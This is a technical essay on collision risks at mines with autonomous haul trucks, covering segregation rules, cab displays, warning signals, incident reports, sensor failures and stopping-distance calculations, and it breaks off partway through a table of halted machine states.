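In May 2019, a semi-autonomous dozer hit a manned excavator at Peabody Energy's Wilpinjong mine in New South Wales, where only a procedure kept the machines apart. Three semi-autonomous dozers were pushing material along parallel strips called slots, and manned machines were supposed to stay out of any active slot. The excavator driver was scraping loose rock off the face behind the slots and adding it to a windrow between the excavator and the dozers. When the excavator moved past the end of the windrow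 into slot 16, a dozer reversed into it. No collision avoidance system was operating, and the trainee supervising the dozers was looking for a fault on a different dozer.

The excavator driver had a legitimate reason to be close to the slots, because the dozers needed a clean bench to reverse onto. The windrow, a by-product of the digging, had separated the machines for only part of the job.

### Supervisors at a conventional mine

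Supervisors, like inexperienced drivers and visitors, can cause these problems. WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 214* describes a case in which supervisors skipped the entry procedure at a site where people drove the trucks.

Heavy vehicles were moving a stockpile during a night shift, using a single-lane road through a controlled area. Anyone who wanted to enter had to radio the senior operator in charge. Supervisors in a light vehicle saw an empty haul truck come through, assumed the way was clear and drove in for a brief inspection without calling. As they left by a ramp, a loaded truck hit their vehicle at about 20 km/h. The vehicle caught on the truck's emergency ladder, and the truck pushed it backwards for about 40 metres down the recently watered ramp. The truck driver stopped only when the supervisors called on the radio. Nobody was physically injured.

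The supervisors had some evidence for their assumption because one truck had just left a single-lane area, but they could have learned about the next truck by making a radio call. They may not have knowingly broken a rule. The site had written a procedure for entering controlled areas but had not put it into effect, and nobody monitored or enforced its system for controlling entry. It also had no separate requirements for supervisors carrying out inspections. WorkSafe WA lists all of these failings as contributory causes.

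This is awkward for the 2026 code, which relies on supervisors to control entry and correct breaches. Others on the shift are unlikely to correct a supervisor who drives in without calling. An electronic gate that treats every vehicle alike has an advantage here, provided that senior staff can't override it for their own convenience.

The site was not unusual. WorkSafe WA's *Health and Safety Bulletin No. 9* covers mine inspection reports from 2019 to 2022, and its list of common problems includes poor compliance with procedures for entering and parking in active mining areas, including autonomous ones. The bulletin groups poor compliance with inadequate procedures and gives no counts, so it is unclear how often each occurred. The list also includes failure to monitor whether drivers follow traffic rules. Without monitoring, managers probably won't find out that people are skipping the entry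 call until there is a collision or a near miss.

### What strict separation costs

Keeping people out disrupts work least when they would be absent anyway. Autonomous underground loaders can keep running through blasting and shift changes, and Haight and Burgess-Limerick cite a productivity gain of about 24%. Much of the disruption falls on other workers. When the NorthParkes mine was preparing for autonomous loaders, staff found that the change would affect every underground task, partly because nobody could enter or pass through a section where the loaders were running.

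The same policy would lose far more production in an open pit, where graders, water carts and clean-up dozers need to work where the trucks drive. If each entry stopped one controller's 25 trucks for ten minutes, the mine would lose about four truck-hours of production, and a busy pit might need many entries in a shift. Stopping only the trucks near the work would lose much less, but safety would then depend on having the right boundary around the work.

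Delay also tempts people to break the rule. The Department of Local Government, Industry Regulation and Safety warns that when a speed limit is lower than the road seems to justify, some drivers ignore it and then begin to disregard other limits. An entry rule that regularly makes people wait for no visible reason could easily have the same effect, including on people who only want a quick look, like the supervisors in report 214.

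Separate roads for light vehicles avoid much of this waiting, and both Western Australian codes favour them, but these roads may still have to cross the haul road. The 2026 code therefore includes a caution that new light-vehicle roads should not increase risk by adding intersections. Four of the six encroachments that Haight and Burgess-Limerick quote happened at intersections. A separate road is clearly worth having if it avoids the haul road altogether, but it may be worse than none if it crosses the haul road several times.

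The 2026 code recommends hard barriers such as windrows over cones or bollards for closing roads and restricted areas. A windrow stops drivers whether they have forgotten the rule or decided to ignore it. But someone has to build it and later remove it, so it is poorly suited to a loading area whose lanes change during a shift. The department therefore advises mines to choose barriers based on how long the closure will last and how serious the hazard is.

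Planning a mine so that people have less reason to enter the autonomous zone is often the cheapest way to keep them away from the machines. Under the 2015 code, planners should consider where to put fuel stations, workshops and meal rooms, and should schedule work to minimise interactions. This is easiest at a new mine. The 2026 code has only a short section on autonomous machines. It lists access to autonomous zones and the segregation of light vehicles as risks to assess, and refers readers to the 2015 code for further details.

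Existing mines often have less choice. One mine operator quoted by Haight and Burgess-Limerick mixes autonomous and driven trucks because its haul routes are too complex for two separate fleets and it wants to introduce the new trucks as fast as it can. It needs to convert 82 trucks before the whole fleet is autonomous. Until then, its drivers share the roads with driverless trucks, and their safety depends much more on knowing where those trucks are about to go.

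## Showing people where a machine will go

Until a driverless truck starts to turn, the turn exists only as data in the control system. A pickup driver who was unsure what a truck would do at a conventional mine could radio its driver, but at an autonomous mine the pickup driver instead has a screen that is part of the site awareness system.

### From position to screen

Each equipped vehicle continuously broadcasts its position, and the control software uses it to update the avoidance boundaries and permission lines shown on screens in manned vehicles. If a manned vehicle or its boundary still enters a truck's path, the truck brakes. It can brake before its own sensors detect anything because the control software already has both positions, which is useful at a blind corner. But a vehicle that isn't broadcasting has no boundary and doesn't appear on anyone's screen. The boundary also stays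 with the vehicle, so it doesn't protect people who get out and walk away.

The screen may give little notice, because a turn beyond the end of the permission line may not appear until the truck is close. The driver also has to match a symbol on a map to a road seen through the windscreen, usually while driving. ISO defines situational awareness as perceiving the things around you and understanding what they mean, possibly including what they will do next, and a screen mostly helps with the perceiving.

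### Lights and horns

People outside a vehicle have no screen, so they depend on signals from the machine itself. ISO's 2017 edition requires every machine to indicate its operating mode, and recommends a flashing green light for manual mode and a flashing blue light for autonomous mode. Where local practice rules out these colours, all machines on the site should use the same scheme, and people must be able to recognise the mode from a safe distance. The recommended colours are probably the same in the current edition, because ISO's list of the main changes in 2019 doesn't mention the lights.

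A machine must also be able to show that it is in approach mode, in which it will not move unless someone on board acts. This signal matters most to a mechanic on foot, but the 2017 table has no colour for it. Sites may therefore choose different colours, which a contractor who moves between mines could misread. A newcomer could also take green, which means that a person is driving, as a sign that the truck is safe to walk up to.

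ISO recommends that autonomous machines be able to give the same audible warnings as the manned machines on the site, such as a set number of horn blasts before a particular action and a regular beep while the machine is moving.

In December 2019, two trucks moved off as people were trying to board them. The people hadn't noticed the mode lights. The second truck's horn sounded as it moved, and the person about to board stepped out of the way. One incident is weak evidence, but people can hear a horn while looking elsewhere. WorkSafe WA's *Significant Incident Report No. 286* (2021) recommends that mines define the states in which people may approach a truck and make those states recognisable in the field.

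None of these signals shows where a truck is going. A flashing blue light means the same thing whether the truck is about to go straight or turn across the road.

### The unmarked loop at Jimblebar

The August 2014 collision at Jimblebar happened on a night shift. A control room operator directed a truck to turn right at the unmarked intersection and drive the new loop, which would bring it under an excavator's bucket on the pit floor.

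A water cart was coming the other way. According to WorkSafe WA's *Collision between an autonomous haul truck and manned water cart*, the online version of report 226, the cart's driver didn't know that the truck was going to turn across the cart's path, and tried to get clear when they realised. The truck detected the cart but was travelling at about 40 km/h and couldn't stop in time. The collision significantly damaged the truck and left the driver with minor injuries. It is a clearer case of harm by a self-driving truck than the technicians' injuries at the same mine.

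If the driver broke a rule, it was probably the duty to give way. On Australian public roads, a vehicle turning right across oncoming traffic has to wait, but mines can reverse this for autonomous trucks. In the January 2018 near miss, the pit permit required the light vehicle to give way to a truck that was turning right from the opposite direction. If Jimblebar had the same rule in 2014, the water-cart driver technically broke it, though a rule can't reasonably require drivers to give way at an intersection that isn't recognisable as one.

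The driver may also have failed to check the screen. WorkSafe WA's phrase, "not fully aware" of the truck's path, could describe someone who never looked, or who looked before the permission line had reached the turn. It could also describe someone who saw the line but couldn't make sense of it because it led where no road was visible. The driver had little time to work it out. At 40 km/h a truck covers about 11 metres a second, and if the cart was going equally fast, the gap would have shrunk by about 67 metres while the driver spent three seconds looking at the road instead of the screen.

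The causes WorkSafe WA lists include inadequate change management (the site's process for planning and assigning roads in the control system) but no breach of a rule by the driver. If the driver did break a rule, it was probably one that nobody could keep without watching the screen almost constantly, and nobody can drive a water cart safely while doing that.

### Drivers who were looking at the screen

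On 8 December 2014, a light vehicle approached a Y-shaped intersection in a Western Australian open pit. Its avoidance boundary crossed the lane of an empty autonomous truck, the truck made an emergency stop, and the vehicles ended up about four metres apart. The investigation, as Burgess-Limerick and colleagues quote it, found that the driver had been concentrating on the site awareness screen. The screen was between the front seats, so using it meant looking away from the road. The intersection's layout also breached the site's traffic plan, and the site was already converting the intersection to a T-shape.

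In January 2015 another light-vehicle driver saw the flashing light of an autonomous truck near an intersection and looked at the screen for its permission line. The line wasn't in view, and as the driver began to zoom out, the truck's headlights turned towards the light vehicle. Both vehicles braked and stopped five to ten metres apart. The driver was checking where the truck would go, as the site's managers would have wanted, but the display was zoomed in too far to show the line.

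The water-cart driver who misread a truck's position in June 2019 had even less information, because glare made it hard to check the screen against the road.

All three drivers were using the equipment for its intended purpose, so reminding them to use it would not have helped. A better-placed screen might have prevented the first near miss, and a map that rescales itself to include the permission line of any nearby truck might have prevented the second. It is harder to say what would have prevented the 2019 case, because the summary leaves out what the driver misread.

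Adding an audible alarm can backfire if operators already get too many alerts, because they may miss the important ones. Operators of semi-autonomous loaders at the NorthParkes mine had to acknowledge so many unimportant fault messages that, at least once, an operator failed to react to a critical one. Haight and Burgess-Limerick report that the mine cut the number of messages. It had more success with changing the picture that operators already watched while steering by remote control. The loader's laser scanners measured the distance to the tunnel walls, and the scan on the screen changed colour when a wall was close.

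Better displays also have a limit, because a map of positions and paths doesn't show how much road a truck needs to stop. In the March 2016 collision, the water-cart driver had seen the truck on the screen but misjudged the gap, and the truck's wheels locked when it braked.

### A truck that was not on the map

In October 2018 an autonomous truck stopped on a ramp, and the site created a single lane so that other autonomous trucks could get past. A worker came to recover the stopped truck and drove it manually up the ramp. It collided with another truck that was passing.

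The recovered truck's site awareness system was still starting up and hadn't begun to broadcast, so the control system had no current position for the truck, and the passing truck continued along its lane. The worker couldn't see the passing truck approaching from behind, and nothing in the cab showed that the broadcast hadn't begun. Haight and Burgess-Limerick point out that every component worked as its designers intended.

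To the control system, this looks like a manned vehicle pulling out in front of a truck, but to the driver it was an ordinary recovery. It would have been safer if the truck couldn't move off until its broadcast was running, or at least if a light in the cab had shown the driver that the broadcast was on. The summary doesn't mention any rule about waiting, and such a rule would require drivers to wait for something they couldn't observe.

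### Lanes that change sides

At Jimblebar, when the lanes at an excavator switched sides, the change surprised dozer drivers who weren't watching their screens. Pascoe and colleagues write that the trucks "sneak up" on these drivers.

The dozer may have encroached on the lane without going anywhere new, because the software put the lane where the dozer was already permitted to be. A dozer driver has to watch the blade and the ground in front of it, so a rule to keep checking the screen distracts from the job. It would help if the software waited for the driver to acknowledge a new lane near the dozer before opening it, although this would slow down loading.

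### How much rule-breaking is really a mismatch?

In most of these cases, the control system's map did not match the view from the cab. At Jimblebar in 2014, the map showed an intersection that nobody could see on the ground. On the ramp in 2018, a moving truck was missing from the map. In the near misses of 2014 and 2015, the map was accurate as far as the summaries show, but the driver couldn't read it without losing time or looking away from the road.

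A site that counts every such event as driver error will tend to respond with more training, when it may need a signpost or a better-placed screen.

It is hard to say how common this is. Of the six encroachments that Haight and Burgess-Limerick quote, four involved a driver who didn't know or misread where the truck was or where it was going. The other two are the misjudged gap in March 2016 and the probable over-trust in January 2018. But the reviewers chose several of these examples to show why the display matters, and the other twelve encroachments could follow a different pattern. So the safest minimum is four in eighteen, and the true number is probably higher because short summaries often leave out what the driver could see.

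### Experiments with better signals

Recent experiments have tested ways for a machine to signal directly to people nearby what it will do next. Most used virtual reality, because a confusing signal from a real truck could get someone hurt.

Lights may do little to show people where a machine will go. *Perceived Safety of Workers in Encounters with Large Industrial AGVs* (Howey, Schreiter and colleagues, 2026) cites indications that people predict a robot's path mainly from its current movement and may ignore its lights and sounds. This fits the near miss in January 2015, when the driver recognised the turn from the movement of the headlights, which is very late to find out on a haul road.

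In one experiment, ten workers at a forklift factory in Hamburg stood still while a self-driving warehouse truck steered around them at walking pace. They preferred it to pass 1.5 to 2 metres away and to start its swerve early. The preferred distance measures comfort rather than safety, and it is of no use for a 290-tonne haul truck. The preference for an early swerve is more relevant, because it suggests that a machine can show people where it will go by changing course sooner than it needs to. The workers also went through the same encounter in virtual reality, and rated it 0.7 points less safe than the real one on a five-point scale. With only ten people the comparison is rough, but it gives some reason to trust the direction of virtual reality results more than the exact numbers.

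Another approach is to project the machine's path onto the ground, which gives pedestrians roughly the information that a permission line gives a driver with a screen. *Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction in Shared Spaces* (Yue, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested this in virtual reality with 18 people, who walked among small vehicles travelling at up to 10 km/h. Participants felt safer, trusted the vehicles more and reported less mental effort when the vehicles projected their paths up to three seconds ahead than when they projected nothing. However, when several vehicles were projecting at once, seven participants had trouble telling whether a vehicle was slowing or stopping. The same problem could easily occur in a busy loading area.

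Three seconds of path is about eight metres at 10 km/h and 33 metres at 40 km/h, and a truck can travel most of those 33 metres before its brakes take effect. A haul truck would therefore have to project much further ahead, onto rough and often sunlit ground. Yue and colleagues note that bright daylight and uneven surfaces make projections harder to see.

The position of a warning also seems to matter. *Occlusion-induced risk and interventions in pedestrian-autonomous truck interactions on multi-lane roads* (Ye, Che and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 54 people aged 20 to 29 crossed a virtual two-lane road. In the most dangerous version, it was raining, autonomous trucks had stopped in the near lane, and a car hidden behind them was approaching in the far lane without yielding. The experiment compared no warning with three warnings: the words "Caution blind spot" on the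 side of the truck, the same words projected onto the road in front of the hidden car, and a three-second alarm.

The alarm, the text and the projection all made people rate the crossing as riskier, by 0.3 to 0.9 points on a ten-point scale. Only the projection improved the measured safety margins. In the far lane, it increased the margin between people and the approaching car by about a quarter of a second, whereas having trucks instead of cars in the near lane had reduced the margin by about 1.5 seconds on average across the main experiment. The gain is small, and because the researchers made about thirty comparisons, a result this strong could turn up by chance. The projection also came from the hidden car while the text was on the truck, so the benefit may come from the location of the warning rather than from projection itself. Still, the results for the alarm and the text are a useful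 caution, because those warnings made people more worried without making them measurably safer.

*See What I See* (2026) supports drawing people's attention to danger. It used a virtual-reality study with 20 participants to test a vehicle display that highlighted nearby hazards as well as the vehicle's own intentions. Participants had significantly fewer potential collisions with surrounding vehicles, felt more confident and reported less mental effort.

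Touch may be more promising than visual signals for a dozer driver who already has a lot to watch. *Enhancing excavation performance and situational awareness* (2025) tested mild electrical signals on the skin with 62 people operating a simulated excavator remotely. The signals reduced their workload, made them more aware of hazards around the machine and improved their control of it, particularly when the task was mentally demanding. Such signals might be harder to feel in a vibrating dozer.

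None of these experiments involved a haul truck or the screen in a manned vehicle's cab, where the drivers in the incident reports made their mistakes. Haight and Burgess-Limerick recommend simulator studies with real operators to improve mining displays. Such a study could measure how long a dozer driver takes to notice that a lane has moved, and whether a different display would shorten that time.

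## Detecting a person or vehicle in the path and braking

The truck still has to avoid a collision if a driver misreads the screen or never looks at it. It depends entirely on its own sensors when the intruder is on foot or in a pickup without site awareness equipment.

A lidar unit sends out laser pulses and times their reflections, and radar does much the same with radio waves. A reflection from a pickup 60 metres away comes back in less than a millionth of a second. The software then has to separate the pickup from dust and stray reflections, which may take several matching scans, and work out whether the pickup is in the truck's path. After that it sends a braking command, but the truck keeps moving at close to full speed until the brakes build up force.

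### What can go wrong with detection

ISO defines a perception system as sensors that detect, locate and recognise a potential feature of interest. The 2017 edition of ISO 17757 lists four ways for this to fail (the examples here are only illustrations):

- The system misses an object or detects it late. At 40 km/h, half a second costs 5.6 metres.
- It reports an object where there is none, perhaps because thick dust reflected the laser.
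- It puts a real object in the wrong place. If somebody is standing at the edge of the lane, an error of two metres can decide whether the truck brakes.
- It puts an object in the wrong class, for instance by taking a person for a road marker.

Incident summaries rarely have enough detail to show whether a machine failed to detect an object or misjudged its position. On 9 October 2018, an autonomous drill rig in Western Australia was moving to a new drill pattern when it hit a parked light vehicle. The site deactivated the rest of its autonomous fleet while it tested the hazard detection systems, but the summary quoted by Haight and Burgess-Limerick doesn't include the results. The rig may have missed the vehicle, or detected it but calculated its position wrongly by a few metres. Either would be worrying, because a parked vehicle should be one of the easier things to detect from a slow machine.

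Protection also depends on where the intruder is. Haight and Burgess-Limerick heard that the trucks' object detection is not effective in reverse, and that trucks had backed into obstacles the system didn't identify. Detection to the side is also limited. A pickup driver who has seen a truck brake for something ahead of it could easily assume it would also brake when reversing.

A perception system can fail in these ways with every component in working order. For example, a sensor with no fault can still miss a person in dust. This is a problem for functional safety, the discipline of ensuring that a control system's safety-related parts work reliably enough for the risk. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), which is about driver assistance in road vehicles, points out that traditional functional safety analysis concentrates on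 faults, while AI-based perception can behave unpredictably without one.

### How far a truck travels before it stops

The stopping distance is the distance the truck covers before its brakes act, plus the distance it covers while braking:

d = vt + v²/(2a)

Here v is the speed in metres per second, t is the delay in seconds and a is the deceleration in metres per second squared. At 40 km/h, or 11.1 m/s, the truck travels about 11 metres during a one-second delay. Braking at 2 m/s² takes another 31 metres, so the truck needs about 42 metres to stop. At 1 m/s² the braking distance doubles and the total is about 73 metres. Both decelerations are illustrative.

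Speed matters most because the formula squares it. At 20 km/h the same two decelerations give stopping distances of 13 and 21 metres.

Slope also greatly affects stopping distance. On a 7-degree ramp, gravity accelerates the truck downhill at about 1.2 m/s². A truck that can brake at 2 m/s² on the flat therefore slows at only 0.8 m/s² going down the ramp, and needs about 88 metres to stop from 40 km/h. If it could brake at only 1 m/s² on the flat, it wouldn't stop on the ramp at all.

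How much a load lengthens a truck's stopping distance depends on whether the brakes or the grip of the tyres limits its braking. *An Overview of Methods and Parameters to Evaluate Detection Performance* (Bickson, Homer and colleagues, 2022) gives the weight of a fairly small haul truck, the Caterpillar 777F, as 74 tonnes empty and 163 tonnes loaded. At the same speed, the loaded truck has 2.2 times as much energy for the brakes to absorb, so it needs a longer distance to stop if the brakes are the limit. If tyre grip is the limit, the load matters much less, because a heavier truck also presses harder on the road.

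Measured stopping distances for loaded autonomous trucks would remove much of this uncertainty, but manufacturers don't appear to publish them. ISO 17757 refers to ISO 3450 for brake performance and test procedures. ISO also recommends that suppliers document the expected and maximum delay before the brakes activate when a person triggers a stop. The same two delays for stops triggered by the sensors would supply t.

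One incident allows a rough estimate of the deceleration a. In July 2017 an unloaded truck was coming down a 7-degree ramp at 47 km/h when its rear wheels lost traction. Medium braking slowed it to 9 km/h. It then left its programmed path, which triggered critical braking, and slid to rest against a windrow. According to the summary quoted by Haight and Burgess-Limerick, the stop took nine seconds, four of them after critical braking began. The truck slowed at about 2.1 m/s² for the first five seconds and about 0.6 m/s² for the last four.

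This evidence comes from one empty truck on an overwatered ramp, and the recorded speeds may be inaccurate if they were measured from slipping wheels. Still, the harder braking seems to have slowed the truck less, probably because it was already sliding.

### Braking on a slippery road

A locked wheel can't steer, and on most surfaces it grips less than one that is turning. In the March 2016 collision, where a water-cart driver misjudged the gap to an approaching truck, the truck braked and began to slow, but then its wheels locked and it hit the cart. According to the summary, the truck's view was impaired because it approached from the cart's offside, and it braked as the cart came into view.

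This is a little puzzling, because the cart had a site awareness screen and was presumably broadcasting its position, so the control system could in principle have stopped the truck before the cart came into view. The cart's avoidance boundary may not have reached the truck's permission line until the driver turned, in which case sharing positions gave no earlier warning than the sensors did.

Even with nobody in the way, a truck can lose control on a wet road. In February 2016, one slid on a road that a water truck had just wetted, returned to its lane for about 45 metres and then left it again. Leaving the lane again triggered a stop, and the truck slid another 20 metres under heavy braking. In May 2018, a truck slid from a wet part of a ramp onto a dry part, spun about 90 degrees and rolled onto the side with the cab.

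Engineers who examined the July 2017 slide concluded that the truck had operated as designed. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues reply that emergency braking in the middle of a slide may not have been the best response. That seems right for an empty road, where easing off the brakes could restore enough grip to steer. With a person 30 metres ahead, the choice is much harder because the truck might need both to brake and to steer.

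In two incidents, an autonomous truck slid after rain and hit another. AMSJ's *WA regulator examining autonomous truck incident* describes the first, at Jimblebar in March 2019, when an unloaded truck lost traction and slid into the path of a loaded one. They were travelling at about 14 and 27 km/h at impact. BHP told the regulator that it had not applied its speed restrictions because the weather changed so suddenly, and the regulator issued an improvement notice. In the second, in February 2020, an autonomous truck ran into the back of another on a pit ramp.

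BHP's explanation shows the weakness of trucks that can't detect a wet road and depend on people to enter a lower speed, since a storm can easily arrive before anyone does. Haight and Burgess-Limerick say it is not known whether autonomous trucks lose traction more often than driven ones, but they think it possible, perhaps probable, that an alert and experienced driver would have adapted. Loss of traction on wet roads made up 27% of Jimblebar's autonomous truck incidents.

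Water-cart drivers also wet the roads to keep down dust. The initial investigation of the July 2017 slide indicated that the ramp had too much water on it. If a driver sprays too much, a truck that has to brake for somebody else several minutes later can have less grip.

Trucks also have to slow gradually when they enter a zone with a lower speed limit. In the early days at Jimblebar, a truck that reached a 20 km/h zone cut its speed from 60 km/h immediately, and such sudden drops featured in six of the mine's incidents.

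Ideally, the truck would measure the grip itself. Haight and Burgess-Limerick describe how designers at the NorthParkes mine added a wheel-slip sensor to the underground loaders to reduce wheel damage. A haul truck that detected slip under light braking could lower its own speed limit and warn the trucks behind it. This wouldn't protect the first truck that reaches a wet patch at full speed, but it also wouldn't depend on somebody noticing the rain.

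Wet roads make over-trust more dangerous. The driver who crossed in front of a turning truck in January 2018 avoided a collision because the truck had enough grip to stop. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues say the same behaviour combined with a loss of traction could plausibly kill someone. A driver who has seen trucks stop many times on dry roads has no good way to know when one won't have enough grip to stop.

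### Stopping for tumbleweed

When a truck can't classify an object, as with the tumbleweed at Jimblebar, it brakes, because the only safe assumption is that the object might be a pickup with someone inside. Stopping for every class of object protects people from misclassification, one of the four perception failures. A better classifier would let trucks drive through tumbleweed, but a truck could then hit a person it had misclassified as tumbleweed.

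The cautious policy causes many unnecessary stops. Jimblebar's 135 possible collisions with other machines amount to roughly one for every 3,700 hours that a driverless truck drove. If each truck also braked for something harmless once every 100 hours, a made-up but modest figure, there would be 37 needless stops for every useful one.

Needless stops can themselves be dangerous. Haight and Burgess-Limerick quote the finding that sudden object detections caused a number of Jimblebar's trucks to slide out of their lanes. A truck that brakes hard for tumbleweed on a wet road may slide into a pickup whose driver was following the rules.

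People also learn to dismiss the warnings. Staff at Jimblebar had to clear trucks to proceed past detected obstacles, some of which were real. In several cases, a truck correctly detected a windrow that surveyors had not yet added to the digital map. Technicians relying on the map could believe nothing was there, and after someone overrode the detection, the truck reversed over the windrow. The same mistake could kill someone if a pickup were parked behind the truck.

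Existing tests allow more false detections than would be acceptable in a truck that brakes by itself. Bickson and colleagues describe a test for reversing alarms, SAE J1741, in which testers move a sheet of plywood from side to side well beyond the detection zone and lay out cinder blocks to imitate kerbs and stones. A system passes if it detects the object in fewer than 10% of tests. False alarms at that rate are a nuisance, but a truck that made an emergency stop for one in ten of the stones it passed would make a haul road unusable, and somebody would soon turn the sensitivity down.

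Lowering the detection system's sensitivity reduces needless stops but makes the truck more likely to miss a person. More sensors or better software can improve this trade-off. In the meantime, sites can remove some causes of needless stops, for example by clearing debris from the road and keeping the map up to date.

### Slowing down before a blind corner

A truck can approach a blind intersection at its normal speed and brake if something appears. Or it can slow down in advance, because it is plausible that something will. The stopping formula, solved for speed, gives the highest speed from which a truck can stop within a distance s:

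v = −at + √(a²t² + 2as)

The table uses a one-second delay and the same illustrative decelerations as before. It assumes a stationary intruder that the truck detects as soon as the corner no longer hides it.

| Distance at detection | Highest safe speed, braking at 2 m/s² | Highest safe speed, braking at 1 m/s² | Impact speed from 40 km/h, braking at 2 m/s² | Impact speed from 40 km/h, braking at 1 m/s² |
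|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 17 km/h | 13 km/h | 40 km/h | 40 km/h |
| 20 m | 26 km/h | 19 km/h | 34 km/h | 37 km/h |
| 30 m | 33 km/h | 25 km/h | 25 km/h | 33 km/h |
| 40 m | 39 km/h | 29 km/h | 10 km/h | 29 km/h |

A truck travelling at 40 km/h with 20 metres of view hits a stalled pickup at 34 km/h or more, even with perfect detection. If it has already slowed to 19 km/h, it stops in time at either deceleration. Better sensors can't prevent the collision at 40 km/h, because lidar can't detect a pickup through a bank of earth.

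The slower truck doesn't need to brake hard, either. At a gentle 0.5 m/s², it slows from 40 to 20 km/h in about 93 metres, so it can start braking well before the corner and leave tyre grip in reserve.

The delay is fairly small. Slowing to 20 km/h, crossing 50 metres of road at that speed and accelerating again adds about ten seconds. On a half-hour trip with four such corners, that would be roughly 2% of the time. For a mine with 50 trucks, this is a noticeable loss, equivalent to about one truck, but shutting down part of the pit each time somebody enters would lose much more production.

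Autonomous trucks already do some slowing in advance. In the 2014 water-cart collision, a truck travelling at 40 km/h detected the cart too late to stop, according to WorkSafe WA. Suppliers then introduced a function that predicts where manned vehicles are heading. It identifies a vehicle on course for a truck's route much earlier, so the truck can slow down before they meet. This is better than a fixed speed limit in one respect, because trucks slow down only when a vehicle is heading for their route.

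But the prediction only works for people and vehicles that broadcast their position, so it can't help a pickup that has lost its escort or a mechanic who has walked round the corner. The case for a low speed at an intersection therefore depends on how likely a person or vehicle without a transmitter is to be there. On a remote stretch of haul road behind a good gate, 40 km/h may be reasonable. That speed is hard to justify near a workshop or a meal room, where people arrive on foot and contractors may take a wrong turn.

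Even at 20 km/h, the truck cannot stop in time if a pickup drives out five metres in front of it. But it would hit the pickup with a quarter of the energy it would have at 40 km/h, and the pickup's driver would have had longer to notice it coming.

### Brakes on the manned vehicle

Manufacturers also sell systems that warn the driver of the intruding vehicle or brake it automatically. These systems were originally meant to help drivers of conventional trucks, who have large blind spots. Bickson and colleagues at NIOSH, the American institute for occupational safety research, found 54 haul truck incidents in fatality reports from 2005 to 2021 and thought such systems might have prevented some of them.

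Two ISO standards cover most of the field. One of them, ISO 16001, is about detecting objects and improving the driver's view. Its test procedures for radar, ultrasonic, electromagnetic and camera systems measure things like the size of the detection zone and how long detection takes. The camera tests also check whether the system can distinguish a person from another object.

ISO 21815 covers systems that assess the risk of a collision before they act. A warning system alerts the driver and leaves them to respond, while an avoidance system can brake the machine or prevent it from moving off. Part 1 of the standard sorts systems by what they can do, such as stopping a parked truck from pulling away or intervening at travelling speed. Part 2 standardises how the collision system communicates with the machine. Part 3, on risk areas and risk levels, was still in development in 2022.

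Caterpillar's Detect is mainly a warning system. According to Womp's *Advancements in Collision Avoidance Systems*, it combines radar and cameras to alert operators to light vehicles and stationary hazards on each side of the machine. Hexagon's Vehicle Intervention System goes further by intervening automatically. Arnoldi (2026) reports in *Tech company Hexagon launches autonomous vehicle intervention system at global scale* that Hexagon launched a new version for surface mines in September 2026, which intervenes in more situations. Hexagon says the system can help prevent collisions, but this is the seller's description of its purpose.

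Automatic braking should help most with slips and mistaken beliefs. If the water cart whose driver misread the map in June 2019 had been fitted with such a system, it might have stopped well short of the intersection. The system also brakes without waiting for the driver to react. It should help less when a driver means to cross in front of a truck, since that driver may look for a way to switch it off. Hard braking can also injure the person inside a manned vehicle or surprise whoever is following, a problem that a truck with no one aboard doesn't have.

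In earlier NIOSH trials on road construction trucks, sensor-based systems produced more nuisance alarms in congested workplaces, and snow and grime built up on cameras in winter. Loading areas are congested, so the alarms may be least useful where machines work closest together.

Bickson and colleagues want standard tests for both false alarms and missed hazards. They describe a framework by researchers for the Australian coal industry that includes close cases as well as obvious ones. In the hazardous cases, two vehicles are clearly going to meet, or the drivers have only slightly misjudged the clearance. In the safe cases, the vehicles pass with plenty of room or with barely enough. The close cases are the useful tests, because almost any system should get the obvious ones right.

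The Australian researchers concluded that some scenarios, including the intersection test, were too dangerous to run with real vehicles, and recommended computer simulation instead. That is sensible, but the evidence for intersections, where many of the encroachments happen, will then depend on how accurately the simulation reproduces wet gravel roads and dirty sensors.

### People on foot

Pedestrians usually have no position broadcast or avoidance boundary, and they are small. At 73 metres, the stopping distance from 40 km/h at the lower deceleration, a person half a metre wide takes up about 0.4 degrees of a sensor's view, while a pickup two metres wide takes up about 1.6. A lidar unit therefore gets far fewer reflections from the person, and dust can block some of those.

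No manufacturer or regulator seems to have published detection rates for people on foot near autonomous haul trucks in 2025 or 2026. Earlier public results don't fill the gap. Bickson and colleagues had no access to most manufacturers' research because it is proprietary. They also report a lack of test methods for systems that recognise particular targets, and a lack of evidence on conditions such as sun glare on a camera.

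The tests described for detecting people are fairly basic. In the Australian coal industry's version, the haul truck stays parked while a person walks towards it at normal pace and stops when the alarm sounds or on reaching a set stopping zone. This maps the detection zone safely, but it doesn't show whether a moving truck would detect the person early enough to stop, or what would happen if the person were crouching beside a wheel.

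In one clear failure from the incident record, two trucks moved off in December 2019 as people were trying to board them. Haight and Burgess-Limerick report that neither truck had detected a person about to board, and that the regulator listed this among the contributory causes. The trucks' sensors may never have covered the area around the boarding ladder. If so, the failure was predictable, and a high detection rate on the road ahead would not have prevented it.

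Machine learning could improve detection, since software trained on many images of people can recognise a person from a partial view. But Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute that has developed person detection for industrial sites, argues that machine learning must meet the same safety standards as conventional software. It notes that explicit methods for showing this are still lacking.

A useful published result would report how often the system missed a person and how often it stopped unnecessarily, along with the distance, the lighting, the amount of dust and the person's posture. It would also need to count these errors per approach instead of per image. A system that misses a person in 5% of images may still do very well if the misses are scattered, because the next image corrects each one a fraction of a second later. But if the misses are all of the same kneeling mechanic in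 a dark jacket, the truck may not brake at all.

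## Stopping a machine and keeping it stopped

After a truck stops, someone often has to walk up to it to repair it or drive it away. They need to know what could make it start again, because a truck that will stay stopped looks much the same as one that will drive off as soon as a nearby pickup moves.

### What "stopped" can mean

ISO defines a halted state as one in which all machine motion has stopped and an operator has to act before it resumes. In approach mode, the machine won't move unless somebody on board acts. Western Australian incident reports use the term "exception mode", which ISO 17757 doesn't define. A truck in exception mode has stopped temporarily with its brakes on, and it can restart by itself once the cause of the stop is gone.

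| State | What puts a truck into it | What ends it | Who may come near |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous mode | An operator engages it from a safe position | A stop or a change of mode | Vehicles that follow the site rules |
| Exception mode | The control system, for example when a vehicle's avoidance boundary enters the truck's path | The cause disappears, and the truck resumes its last command | Nobody on foot |
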